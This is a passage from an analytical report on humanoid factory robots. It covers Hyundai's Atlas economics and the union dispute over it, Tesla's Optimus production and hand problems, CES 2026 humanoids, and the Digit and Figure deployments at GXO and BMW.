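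|---|---|---|---|
| $130,000, two shifts | 1.0 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| $130,000, one shift | 2.2 years | 4.0 years | 6.8 years |
| $300,000, two shifts | 2.6 years | 4.9 years | 8.8 years |
| $300,000, one shift | 7.1 years | 20 years | never, in practice |

Any result over five years means the robot wears out before it pays for itself. The claim holds only for the cheaper robot in two-shift work, and only if Atlas reaches at least 59% of a worker's speed. A $300,000 Atlas would have to be about 23% faster than the worker. The table leaves out interest, the months of computer integration and the cost of teaching Atlas each new part, all of which lengthen the payback period.

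Outsiders will find it hard to judge how quickly Atlas pays for itself at Hyundai, because the group is both buyer and seller. If Boston Dynamics sold Atlas to a Hyundai plant below cost, the plant could report a quick payback while the group lost money. The price an outside company agrees to pay would be better evidence. Boston Dynamics told Lee that it was already talking to possible customers in aerospace, food, logistics and other industries.

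### Can Hyundai keep its dates?

Hyundai's strongest advantage is that it can be its own first customer. Other humanoid makers have to persuade a factory to try their robots before they can justify a large production line, and their robots stay expensive until they build at that scale. Hyundai can order the robots, build them and choose where they work. Kim Heung-soo, an executive vice president, told investors that this removes the uncertainty of entering a new market.

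The group is also making commitments that would be hard to reverse. Mobis is doubling its robotics staff and selling its lamp business to the French supplier OP Mobility. The lamp business had sales of 2.5 trillion won last year. iNews24 reports that Mobis is selling it partly to concentrate its resources on future businesses such as robotics, and partly because it saw too little potential in lamps.

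Because Hyundai controls its own orders, a large number of robots in its plants would be weaker evidence of success than the same number sold elsewhere. Hyundai might keep robots that an outside customer would send back for missing their targets, because investors have already driven up the company's share price partly in the hope of robot factories.

The biggest gap in the plan is Atlas's reliability. According to Hyundai's slides, Spot works 3,000 hours between human interventions, or nine months of two-shift work, but the slides include no such figure for Atlas. Atlas does not need to match Spot. Even if each robot needed brief help once an hour, one attendant could look after many of them. A few months of ordinary shifts at the training center would be enough to show whether Atlas meets that modest standard.

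Past targets for humanoids are another reason for doubt. Tesla, which also owns the factories where its robots are supposed to work, planned to build thousands of Optimus robots in 2025 and fell far short. Hyundai's promise for 2028 is easier to keep because the company specified a job and a plant but no number of robots. A few dozen Atlas robots sequencing parts at the Metaplant by the end of 2028 would fulfill it, which looks achievable.

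Assembly by 2030 is much harder than sequencing, because Atlas will have to keep pace with the line and push in clips and connectors. In October 2026 Mobis and Boston Dynamics were still developing the hand for mass production. They have until 2030 to finish it, prove that it lasts and train Atlas to do assembly work with it. That is about as much time as there is between Boston Dynamics' 2024 engine-cover video and the first sequencing jobs, planned for 2028.

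## The Hyundai union's dispute over Atlas

Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea, a branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union with nearly 40,000 members, has opposed the Atlas plan since January 2026. Its members each went on strike for 60 hours that summer, partly over robots. The settlement they approved on August 31 raised their pay but gave the union no veto over Atlas.

### The January letter

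On January 22, with Hyundai's shares near a record, the union told its members in a letter that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without a labor agreement. In the letter, the union also predicted "employment shocks" and accused Hyundai of using robots to cut staff and raise profits, according to *Hyundai Labor Union Sounds Alarm on Plan to Deploy Humanoid Robots* (Yang and Jin, 2026). The union said of the company's soaring market value, "We don't know whether to laugh or cry" (The Asia Business Daily, 2026).

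Hyundai had assigned Atlas only to Georgia, from 2028, so the robot was not about to replace anyone in Korea. But the company hoped to extend it to all its production sites. In July, Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) reported that Hyundai had still not decided whether to use humanoids in its Korean plants.

The union had good reason to start early. Once humanoids are working in a plant, unions usually bargain only over retraining and severance, as humanoid.guide's *Hyundai Workers Strike Over Atlas Humanoid Deployment* notes. Before that, a union can still try to set the terms on which the robots are brought in. But the union could not name a specific job that Atlas was about to take, so Hyundai could easily call the discussion premature.

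### Consent, guarantee or consultation

The annual wage talks opened on May 6. At the eighth round, in June, the union said that AI must not be used to replace workers and asked for joint discussions on job security. Hyundai answered that existing laws gave enough protection and that it was too early to predict the effect on employment, according to 헤럴드경제's *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*.

Reports differ on how much control the union wanted. humanoid.guide lists a formal right to approve or refuse humanoids among the union's demands, while *Hyundai workers strike after talks collapse over pay and factory robots* (Gilbert, 2026) mentions only consultation. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) quotes the demand as "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI".

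The demand that Lee quotes is for a job guarantee, under which Hyundai could bring in as many robots as it liked, provided that it kept its workers and their conditions. In its January letter, however, the union clearly claimed a veto, which would let it keep out even a robot that threatened nobody's job.

Two of the union's other demands were also related to robots. It wanted fixed monthly salaries because production workers receive hourly pay plus allowances for overtime and night shifts, so a robot that took over the extra hours would cut their income even if nobody lost a job. It also wanted to raise the retirement age from 60 to 65, mainly because many workers have to leave before they can draw a pension. A higher retirement age would also slow the introduction of robots, since Hyundai can most easily avoid layoffs by not replacing workers who retire.

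The workers most exposed to Atlas may have had no say in the dispute. Subcontractors employ many of the people who sequence parts at Hyundai's Korean plants, and Hyundai refused to discuss subcontracted workers in the wage talks. South Korea's new Yellow Envelope Act can require a company to bargain with its subcontractors' employees. In June a regional labor commission was still considering whether Hyundai counted as the subcontracted workers' employer.

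### Sixty hours of strikes

On June 24 the members voted to strike. *Hyundai workers seek consent rights on Atlas deployment*, from humanoid.guide, puts the vote in favor at 86.65% of 39,668 members. In the first partial strike, which began on July 13, each shift stopped two hours early for three days. Later strikes lasted four hours per shift, and on August 21 the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. iNews24 counts 15 strikes, or 60 hours for each worker. Because the plants run two shifts, the production lines stopped for 120 hours.

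Estimates of the lost sales differ widely, but the price per car shows which are plausible. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) gives about 55,200 cars and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion). That is about 42 million won ($30,000) per car, a normal price for a Hyundai. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1 trillion won, or only about 18 million won per car. This lower total is probably a cautious minimum or an older estimate.

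Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026) reports lost production of 54,000 cars but lost sales of only 20.128 billion won, or less than $300 per car. The original Korean figure was probably 2.0128 trillion won. All of these figures are for lost sales, not lost profits, and Hyundai can recover some of the sales by building the missing cars later.

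The Korea Times also gives the union 400,000 members, about ten times the actual number. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) puts membership at 39,638, which is the sum of the 31,166 votes and 8,472 abstentions it reports for the August ballot.

### The deal

The two sides reached a tentative agreement on August 25, 111 days after the talks began.

| Issue | What the union asked for | What it got |
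|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI | Consent to robots, or guaranteed jobs and conditions | Information and discussion |
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won (about $72) more |
| Performance bonus | 30% of the previous year's net profit | 400% of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won, with 15 shares |
| Regular bonus | An increase to 800% | Further talks in 2027 |
| Retirement age | 65 | 60 until the law changes |
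| Fixed monthly salaries | A change from hourly pay | A study, then a joint task force |
| Hiring | More production workers | 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |

The terms on robots are the vaguest in the agreement. According to a Hyundai statement quoted by The Korea Times, the two sides agreed to "transparently share information on new projects" and how Hyundai carries them out, and to deal with changes in the industry together. Reuters, which saw the agreement, reported that it also includes a promise to discuss employment when Hyundai rolls out new businesses (*Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, 2026, carried by AsiaOne). iNews24 reports that the union also accepted that robotics and physical AI (AI that controls machines) are essential to Hyundai's competitiveness.

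Under these terms, if Hyundai wanted to bring 50 Atlas robots to its main Korean plant, in Ulsan, in 2030, it would have to tell the union and discuss what would happen to the workers, but it would not need the union's agreement. This is much less than the union claimed in January, but more than Hyundai offered in June, when it argued that existing laws were enough. The union can ask for a right of consent again in the 2027 talks, before Atlas is due to start its first regular job.

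*로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) interprets the deal as a trade in which Hyundai gets room to change its factories and the workers get more job security. The 500 new jobs are the only firm number on the workers' side, equal to just 1.3% of the union's membership. *현대차, 2027~2028년 기술직 500명 채용···노사 잠정 합의* (이, 2026) explains that Hyundai needs people anyway, to replace retiring workers and run new plants.

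On August 31, 61.55% of those voting approved the deal, a margin of 23 percentage points. Because many members stayed away, only 48% of the whole membership voted yes. World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), a hostile account from the far left, calls the vote close despite that margin. It also reports that Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade. At that average rate, 500 new workers would make up for about six months of cuts.

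The union at Kia reached a tentative deal on August 25, with the same increase in base pay and no strike. In a separate accord, Kia and its union promised to respond jointly to changes in the industry and to try to turn greater competitiveness into job security. The promise is no stronger than Hyundai's, although Kia has also scheduled Atlas for its Georgia plant in 2029.

### How much of the strike was about robots

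Several headlines described the strike as a protest against Atlas. Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, called it the first strike in the world's car industry to halt a plant over humanoids. Semafor's *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids* (2026) repeated a similar claim from *The Wall Street Journal*, but said the two sides were also deadlocked over wages and bonuses.

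The order of events suggests that robots were not the main obstacle, since Hyundai and the union had made progress on both AI and fixed salaries before the first strike. On July 6, a week before that strike, 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) reported that the two sides were close to agreeing that Hyundai would consult the union about AI. The next day, *현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'* (양, 2026) reported that they were moving closer on pay but were still far apart on retirement and hiring. On July 8 they agreed to study fixed monthly salaries.

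Korean reports from the end of the strike also don't list robots among the main disputes. iNews24 lists pay and performance bonuses, the regular bonus, the retirement age and the return of dismissed workers, and 헤럴드경제 미주판 gives nearly the same list. Lee, however, counts AI and robotics among the key issues that delayed the deal, and Reuters includes protection against automation among the demands behind the full-day strike.

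Lee is right that the issue was real, especially since the demands on retirement and hiring were partly about a future with fewer workers. But the union returned to work, and most voters approved the deal, even though it included no right to refuse robots. That would have been a very poor result if Atlas had been the main reason for the strike. More likely, the strike was mainly over pay and retirement, and Atlas added to workers' fears for their jobs.

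### Three workers or one robot

The union's best argument is a cost comparison. Employing three workers at 100 million won (about $68,000) each costs Hyundai 300 million won a year. After Hyundai buys a robot, it pays only for upkeep, which The Korea Times (2026) puts at up to 14 million won a year.

The comparison leaves out the purchase price, but including it doesn't change the result much. If Atlas costs about 200 million won ($130,000) and lasts five years, the purchase price comes to 40 million won a year, plus 14 million for maintenance. It would pay for itself by doing just over half of one worker's job. At $300,000, the higher outside estimate of what Atlas costs to make, it would need to do slightly more than one worker's job. If it could do the work of three people over three shifts, Hyundai would save a great deal even at the higher price.

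These calculations also leave out attendants, software and the time Atlas spends waiting for help. The union's argument and Hyundai's share price therefore both depend on the assumption that Atlas will work reliably at close to a person's speed. If it doesn't, it will be a poor investment and will threaten few jobs.

The union also fears that production will move to Georgia, which could happen whether or not Atlas works. According to the union, the Metaplant had capacity for fewer than 100,000 cars a year in January, and Hyundai plans to raise this to more than 500,000 by 2028. Hyundai lost about 460 cars for each hour the strikes stopped its lines, or about 7,400 for a normal two-shift day. The additional 400,000 cars a year in Georgia would equal about 54 days of Korean production, more than a fifth of a working year.

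Not all of those cars would replace exports from Korea, because Hyundai also hopes to sell more cars overall. But US tariffs give it a strong reason to build in America, with or without humanoids. Over the next few years, Georgia's ordinary assembly lines may be a bigger threat to workers in Ulsan than its humanoids.

### Hyundai's answer

Hyundai's vice chairman, Jang Jaehoon, said at CES that the robots would do dangerous, repetitive and unpopular work and create new kinds of jobs. José Muñoz, Hyundai Motor's president, argued in April that people should not see robots only as a way to cut staff, according to The Asia Business Daily (2026).

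The argument about unpleasant work is strong for parts sequencing, a job that new workers often quit within weeks. A robot that takes over the heaviest lifts could prevent back injuries and help older employees keep working until 65, if they have another job to move to. An estimate of how many injuries Atlas could prevent would make the argument more convincing, but Hyundai would also have to count any new injuries from falling robots.

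Hyundai's most serious argument is that it must stay competitive. Its operating profit fell 30.8% in the first quarter of 2026 after the US imposed tariffs, and Chinese carmakers are growing quickly. If rivals automate and Hyundai doesn't, its workers could lose their jobs because its cars cost too much. Keeping humanoids out would also not be enough to protect jobs, since Hyundai cut nearly 10,000 over the past decade without using Atlas.

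The promise of new work is weaker. humanoid.guide lists training, supervising and maintaining robots as jobs workers could move into. Ten robots that matched a person's speed over two shifts would do the work of 20 people. Even if they needed two attendants a day, one per shift, and three more people for training and repairs, 15 of the 20 jobs would disappear. Atlas can pay for itself in two years only if it needs much less labor than it replaces, so Hyundai can't promise both that return and an equal number of new jobs in the same plant.

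Building the robots will also create jobs, but Hyundai plans to put its main robot and actuator factories in the United States. Korean workers would benefit mostly through research and parts supply.

### The workers in Georgia

The Metaplant opened without a union, so its workers have nobody to negotiate a deal like the one in Korea. Their position also differs because the plant is growing. Hyundai could bring in hundreds of robots there and still hire people, so Atlas might reduce future jobs without eliminating current ones.

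The best-known labor dispute at the site was over immigration. On September 4, 2025, US immigration agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building next to the car factory. They detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Koreans, many of whom had come to install equipment. Most of the Koreans flew home about a week later, and Hyundai said the raid would delay the battery plant by at least two to three months. The site evidently depended on visiting specialists, and a new robot factory would probably need them too.

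Public subsidies give Georgia some influence over Hyundai's hiring. In 2022 the state and local governments promised the company incentives worth about $1.8 billion for a project meant to create 8,100 jobs. The incentives include a tax credit of $5,250 a year for each new job, for five years. The credit alone would do little to discourage automation, since replacing a full-time worker who costs $40 an hour would save about $80,000 a year before the cost of the robot. Hyundai has a stronger reason to keep hiring because it could have to repay other incentives if it falls far short of the jobs target.

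## Tesla's Optimus

Tesla plans to use its humanoid, Optimus, in its own car plants before selling it to others, much as Hyundai plans to do with Atlas. But Tesla moved to a high-volume production line far earlier. By late summer 2026 it was building hundreds of robots a week, although it was getting little useful work out of them.

The current version is V3, the third generation. In its report for the third quarter of 2026, Tesla called the robots from its new line in Fremont, California, the first of production quality. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its manufacturing process is now suitable for a commercial product. But *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that V3 is not the version Tesla plans to sell, and that the commercial version still has to pass stricter durability tests. Lambert's article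 summarizes The Information's investigation of the production line, *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*.

Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. It has not published a total, but if it built 300 a week from August through November, it made about 5,000 in those four months. At that rate, Tesla needs less than two weeks to match the 500 robots Boston Dynamics deployed in all of 2025.

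Lambert writes that most of the robots stay inside Tesla for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories work under supervision in tightly controlled areas, and engineers have programmed them for specific tasks. Tesla has not published their speed, their error rate or how often they need help. In October 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said Optimus was guiding visitors around the company's Palo Alto office without human control, according to GMT8 Press' *Tesla, Inc. (TSLA.US) Q3 conference call* (2025). Guiding visitors is a reasonable test of walking and navigation but hardly involves the hands.

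Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists a design capacity of one million robots a year for the Fremont line and ten million for a second line in Texas. One million a year is about 20,000 a week, so "several hundred" is at most 5% of the Fremont line's capacity. Musk said in October that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the Fremont line but would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach full speed (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Drone footage from September showed most of the new Texas factory's steel frame standing (Zhou, 2026, *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*).

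Tesla expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. At the annual meeting on December 3, 2026, Musk said a useful Optimus would be in production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). Musk had given the same date in October and did not say how many robots "at scale" means (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026).

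### Targets and results

Tesla has missed most of its earlier targets for Optimus. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Tesla aimed to build several thousand robots that year. LongPort gives the targets as 5,000 for 2025 and 50,000 for 2026, and reports that Tesla dropped the 2025 target because of trouble with the hands. The dates for V3 and its production line come from Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

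| Target | Set in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| High production for other companies in 2026 | July 2024 | Tesla now expects its first outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
| 5,000 robots in 2025 | Early 2025 | Missed; output was still only dozens a week in spring 2026 |
| 50,000 robots in 2026 | Early 2025 | Out of reach; even 1,000 a week from August to December would make only about 22,000 |
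| Unveiling of V3 in February or March 2026 | October 2025 | Tesla's report for that quarter mentions no unveiling |
| A line for one million robots a year by the end of 2026 | October 2025 | Mostly installed by October 2026, but running far below capacity |

Tesla has done better with factories than with robots. In January 2026 it promised to start its first Optimus production line before the end of the year (Hawkins, *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*), and it did. It stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May to free the space in Fremont. Tesla's managers wanted to be making more than 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026, but in its third-quarter update the company describes Fremont only as an "Early Ramp" and sets no public output target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026).

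### Learning by watching people

Boston Dynamics trains Atlas for handling work mainly by having operators steer the robot through a task. In 2025 Tesla reportedly shifted from this method to video of people at work. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, described the current approach in a July 2026 earnings call transcribed by AllMind (2026). Optimus learns from observing Tesla's factory workers and from internet videos of people doing industrial and household tasks. A dedicated team adds a smaller number of high-quality demonstrations. The robots then practice the tasks and improve through reinforcement learning, in simulation and in what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy.

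Teleoperation records the commands that moved the robot's joints. A video of a worker fitting a clip contains no such commands, so software has to estimate the position of each finger, even when the part hides some of them, and convert those positions into joint angles for Optimus. The video also doesn't record how hard the worker pushed.

This helps explain why Tesla wants such a humanlike hand. Elluswamy said Optimus has a human form largely so it can learn from people. If Optimus had three fingers and a thumb, like Atlas, Tesla would need to find another way for it to do everything a worker does with the little finger. Boston Dynamics can leave that finger out more easily because its operators demonstrate each task with the robot's own hand.

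Video is much easier to collect in large amounts than teleoperation data. A hundred workers filmed for eight hours would produce 800 hours of recordings, more than the 545 hours of its own demonstrations that Toyota's institute used to train its large behavior model. The workers would also be doing their normal jobs at normal speed, instead of working slowly through a headset. But an hour of video is less useful than an hour of teleoperation if the robot can't reproduce what it shows, and Tesla has not published a comparison.

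There is little public evidence for Tesla's method. A company video from May 2025 shows Optimus vacuuming, stirring a pot and throwing away trash. Tesla said the robot had learned these skills partly from first-person video of people, but gave no success rates. The dances that Atlas learned from phone videos offer only indirect support, because fastening a clip depends on small forces at the fingertips, which is why Rodney Brooks objects to this kind of training.

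The Optimus Academy could supply some of this missing information, because a robot that practices with real clips can measure its own forces. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for the academy, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). If 10,000 of them practiced for 16 hours a day, they would collect a million hours of experience in less than a week. For hand work, this could be more valuable than practice in a simulator, because simulators handle soft materials poorly.

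The Academy would also wear out a lot of hands. If each hand lasted, hypothetically, a month in constant use, 10,000 robots would need 20,000 new hands a month. Someone would have to reset the parts after each attempt and pick up robots that fell. Tesla will get much less from the Academy if it can't first make the hands durable.

### The hand and the gears

On a call in October 2026, Musk said the hand was Optimus's main unsolved hardware problem. A year earlier, he had named the hand and forearm as the hardest part of the robot. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but withstand constant wear, and they can't heal as human skin does. A Tesla engineer on the same call said the robot's custom gears were not yet reliable enough. Lambert reports that Tesla was also dealing with misaligned parts on the production line and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at high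 volume.

The hand that Tesla presented in late 2024 had 22 degrees of freedom, compared with 13 in Atlas's new hand. More joints allow finer movements but add parts that can fail. If each hand had 22 actuators, with the 0.1% failure rate assumed earlier, a robot would have a 4.3% chance of a hand failure in a shift, compared with 2.6% for Atlas.

A shortage of gears could limit production even if the hand works. According to 凤凰网, Musk told shareholders that a million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, about six times current world output. These compact gears turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement. By Musk's figures, even 1,000 robots a week would use nearly a third of world output. Tesla therefore has to build much of its supply chain itself or pay others to expand, and it has been auditing Chinese suppliers.

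### Optimus and Atlas compared

| | Optimus | Atlas (product version) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | about 70 kg | 90 kg |
| Hand | humanlike; 22 degrees of freedom in the 2024 design | four digits, 13 degrees of freedom |
| First workplace | Tesla's plants, already in use under supervision | Hyundai's Georgia plant, regular work from 2028 |
| First outside industrial use | deliveries around the end of 2027 | tests at GlobalFoundries from early 2027 |
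| Price | $20,000 to $30,000, Musk's long-term target | none published; outside estimates start at $130,000 |
| Planned capacity | 1 million a year in Fremont, later 10 million in Texas | part of a factory for 30,000 robots a year |
| Published evidence | company videos and statements, no success rates | live sorting, technical reports on training, no factory figures |

The price difference would matter a great deal if Tesla met its target and Optimus could work with little supervision. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for Atlas, a $25,000 Optimus would cost about $5.90 an hour at a worker's speed. At half that speed, the same work would cost $11.75, still less than the $13.75 for a full-speed Atlas bought for $130,000. But these figures assume one attendant for every ten robots. With one for every two, the same work by the half-speed Optimus would cost $43.75, more than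 the $40 an hour assumed for a worker.

Boston Dynamics has better public evidence than Tesla that its robot can do a factory job, because Atlas sorted roof moldings live at CES. 胡 notes that Tesla has shown comparatively few handling tasks since it introduced Optimus. In October 2026 Musk promised to show, within a month or two, a video of the robot doing things that nobody had programmed in advance. Such a video would help, but a success rate from one of Tesla's own production lines would be much stronger evidence.

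Musk dismisses the demonstrations of rival humanoids as "pre-programmed or remote controlled". That description was wrong for the sorting at CES, which Atlas did autonomously. His claim that no humanoid could yet do general tasks on request was better supported, but it applies to Optimus too.

### The case for Tesla's approach

The strongest case for Tesla is that it knows how to build complicated machines by the million and has the money to try again. It held $44.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March 2026. In July it expected to spend more than $25 billion that year on factories and equipment, nearly as much as Hyundai plans to invest in the United States over four years. That money also pays for cars, batteries and chips, but few other humanoid makers could afford to build thousands of robots just for practice.

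Designing its own chips could also help Tesla. It finished designing its AI5 processor in April 2026 and plans to put it in Optimus around April 2027. The chip should have roughly ten times the computing power of the current one. Tesla can design it around its own neural networks and doesn't have to pay another chipmaker's profit margin on every robot. But a delay to the chip could delay the robot, while Boston Dynamics can already buy a suitable computer from Nvidia.

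Tesla also wants to reuse its self-driving technology for Optimus. The same team works on both products, and both use a network that turns camera images directly into controls. Elluswamy said in July that Tesla's driverless taxis had covered more than 380,000 miles without a notable incident. That gives Tesla experience with AI that has to act safely in public. But unlike a car, which has to avoid touching things, a factory robot has to grip, push and insert them. Tesla's customers also supplied driving data from millions of cars, and Musk acknowledges that Optimus has no such fleet.

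Critics object that Tesla is increasing production before it has a robot worth producing. Lambert argues that Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng are at least as far along, despite Musk's claim that nobody is close. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* that Tesla's operating profit fell 56% in the third quarter as it spent more on AI and Optimus. Musk also has a personal interest in high targets, because delivering one million robots is one of the goals in his 2025 pay award.

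Building early makes some sense, because engineers find many faults only when they make a part thousands of times, and Tesla needs the robots for its Academy. But a few hundred a week may already be enough for both purposes. At 300 a week, Tesla could build the first 10,000 practice robots in about eight months. Going much faster before the hand is finished would mean buying tools and parts for a design that is still changing, and possibly replacing the hands on every robot already built.

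## Other humanoids at CES 2026 and at work

Atlas was one of many humanoids at CES 2026, and most of the others also walked, waved or danced. Chinese companies shipped tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026, many to laboratories and shows. American companies have far fewer, but some of those robots have worked regular shifts in warehouses and car plants, which Atlas has yet to do.

### On the show floor

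AgiBot, a Shanghai company that ships more humanoids than any other, gave a performance much like the Atlas stage show. Engadget's *Agibot's humanoid robots can give directions and learn your TikTok dances* (2026) describes the human-sized A2 and the smaller X2 walking around, waving at passersby and dancing. The A2 danced mainly with its arms, while the X2 was nimbler on its feet. An AgiBot employee partly steered both with a controller. The company said the robots could also move on their own once their sensors had mapped a space.

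Unitree, from Hangzhou, exhibited its mass-produced G1 and a new full-size humanoid, the H2, according to CNMRA. BGR's *4 Cool Robots You Might Have Missed From CES 2026* notes that anyone could already buy a G1. The same article covers the T800 from EngineAI, another Chinese company, which designed the robot's joints for martial arts and hard kicks.

LG's CLOiD attempted more useful work. Particle.news' *CES 2026 Puts AI-Powered Robots on a Path From Demo to Deployment* reports that it folded laundry and prepared food while communicating with LG's household appliances. CLOiD has two arms but a wheeled base, so it is only loosely a humanoid.

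| Robot | What it did live | Who steered it | For sale in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas prototype | Walked and waved on stage, sorted roof moldings at the booth | A pilot on stage; nobody during the sorting, with engineers ready to step in | No; Boston Dynamics had committed all product robots for 2026 |
| AgiBot A2 and X2 | Walked, waved, danced | Partly a company employee | In China; no US date or price |
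| Unitree G1 and H2 | Kung fu by the G1, according to Greverse | Unclear | G1 yes |
| LG CLOiD | Folded laundry, prepared food | Unclear | No |
| EngineAI T800 | Appeared as a fighting robot | Unclear | No date for Western buyers |

Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026) describes a humanoid at the Mandalay Bay resort performing a preprogrammed wave for a crowd with phone cameras. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told a panel at the show that his company had been doing "YouTube-video parkour" ten years earlier, and that "the hard stuff is useful work."

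S&P Global (2026) asked teams exhibiting humanoids at CES 2026 about their plans, and most expected to spend the next few years in research or pilot programs. They said little about timing and even less about prices.

### Digit's small numbers

Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, has the longest commercial record with humanoids. Since 2024, Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage bins) at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, for the logistics company GXO. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) calls this the only humanoid deployment that a customer has publicly confirmed, but BMW has also confirmed one, described below. Agility's slides from October 2026 list three robots at GXO.

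Over two years of 250 working days each, 100,000 totes averages only 200 a day. A worker moving one tote every 30 seconds would finish that in an hour and 40 minutes. The robots may have moved many more on some days and none on others, but neither company has published hours or hourly rates for the site. Agility reports an accuracy of about 98% "while on-task", which excludes any time Digit spent waiting for help.

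Agility's other customers also have only a few robots each. The parts maker Schaeffler has twice said that three Digits work in its US plants, while Agility's slides list eight. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm has contracted for seven and was deploying three in April. A June article in The Robot Report included Agility's claim of "proven, active commercial deployments" but described Digit as being in commercial trials, which is more accurate given these numbers.

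Agility listed on the Nasdaq on November 5, 2026, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. It reported in its filings revenue of $174,362 for the first half of the year and no robot sales.

Agility's new order is much larger. One customer has agreed to rent 1,000 Digit 5 robots for three years for more than $300 million. That is about $100,000 per robot per year, or $8,300 a month. It is slightly more than the $7,500 a month Hyundai would need to charge for a $300,000 Atlas under the earlier assumptions. At that rate, Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 would equal the rent for three or four robots.

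However, the customer is a related party, meaning it has ties to Agility beyond the contract, and the order depends on the robot meeting milestones. The deal also includes warrants (rights to buy shares) that vest as Agility deploys the robots. If the customer holds them, it is in effect paying less for the robots than the contract price. Agility has built about ten Digit 5 robots and plans general sales for the end of 2027.

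GXO's decisions are better evidence of demand, because GXO is a large company that has seen Digit work. It will add Digits at two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, in early 2027. But its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says GXO has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects to in a couple of years.

GXO is also trying other suppliers. On November 12 it signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 Apollo robots from Apptronik over four years, starting in late 2027. The two companies have tested Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's site. A letter of intent normally lets the customer withdraw, so Apptronik's strongest evidence is still the bracket sorting at Mercedes-Benz.

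### Figure's eleven months at BMW

The California company Figure has published more about its work at a car plant than any other American humanoid maker. Its Figure 02 robot loaded sheet metal at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It took three parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them together. It had about two seconds to place the parts within five millimeters of the right position.

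Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the totals: more than 1,250 hours of operation, 90,000 parts and 30,000 cars. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) adds that two robots did the work. Because the robot loaded three parts at a time, the totals also reveal some of the averages:

| Published total | What it implies |
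|---|---|
| 90,000 parts | 30,000 loads, or one per car |
| 1,250 hours | 150 seconds per load |
| Ten-hour shifts | 125 shifts, or 25 five-day weeks |
| 1.2 million steps | 40 steps per load |

BMW required a full cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. At that pace, 30,000 loads would take 700 hours, or 56% of the running time. The remaining hours may include practice, waiting for cars and stoppages elsewhere on the line, so the difference doesn't prove that Figure 02 was too slow. Figure could settle the question by publishing the average cycle time.

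Figure's two other targets were for the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and for no person to have to pause or reset it. At 240 loads a shift, the first target allows at most two bad loads. The second is even stricter, because the robot would have to correct those two loads by itself. Figure says it logged every intervention, but it published only the targets.

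The account gives more detail about hardware. The forearm failed most often because it had to fit three degrees of freedom, electronics and cables into a small, hot space. This weakness emerged over a few months of factory shifts and could easily have gone unnoticed in a short demonstration. For the next model, Figure 03, engineers removed a circuit board and the moving cables, and connected the wrist motors directly to the main computer. Boston Dynamics similarly designed Atlas so that no wires cross its rotating joints.

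#### The dispute over the "fleet"

In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet of robots" was "performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. But BMW's spokesperson told Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, that only one robot at a time had practiced picking up and placing parts outside production hours until sometime in March. The spokesperson said it then began doing the same job during live production.

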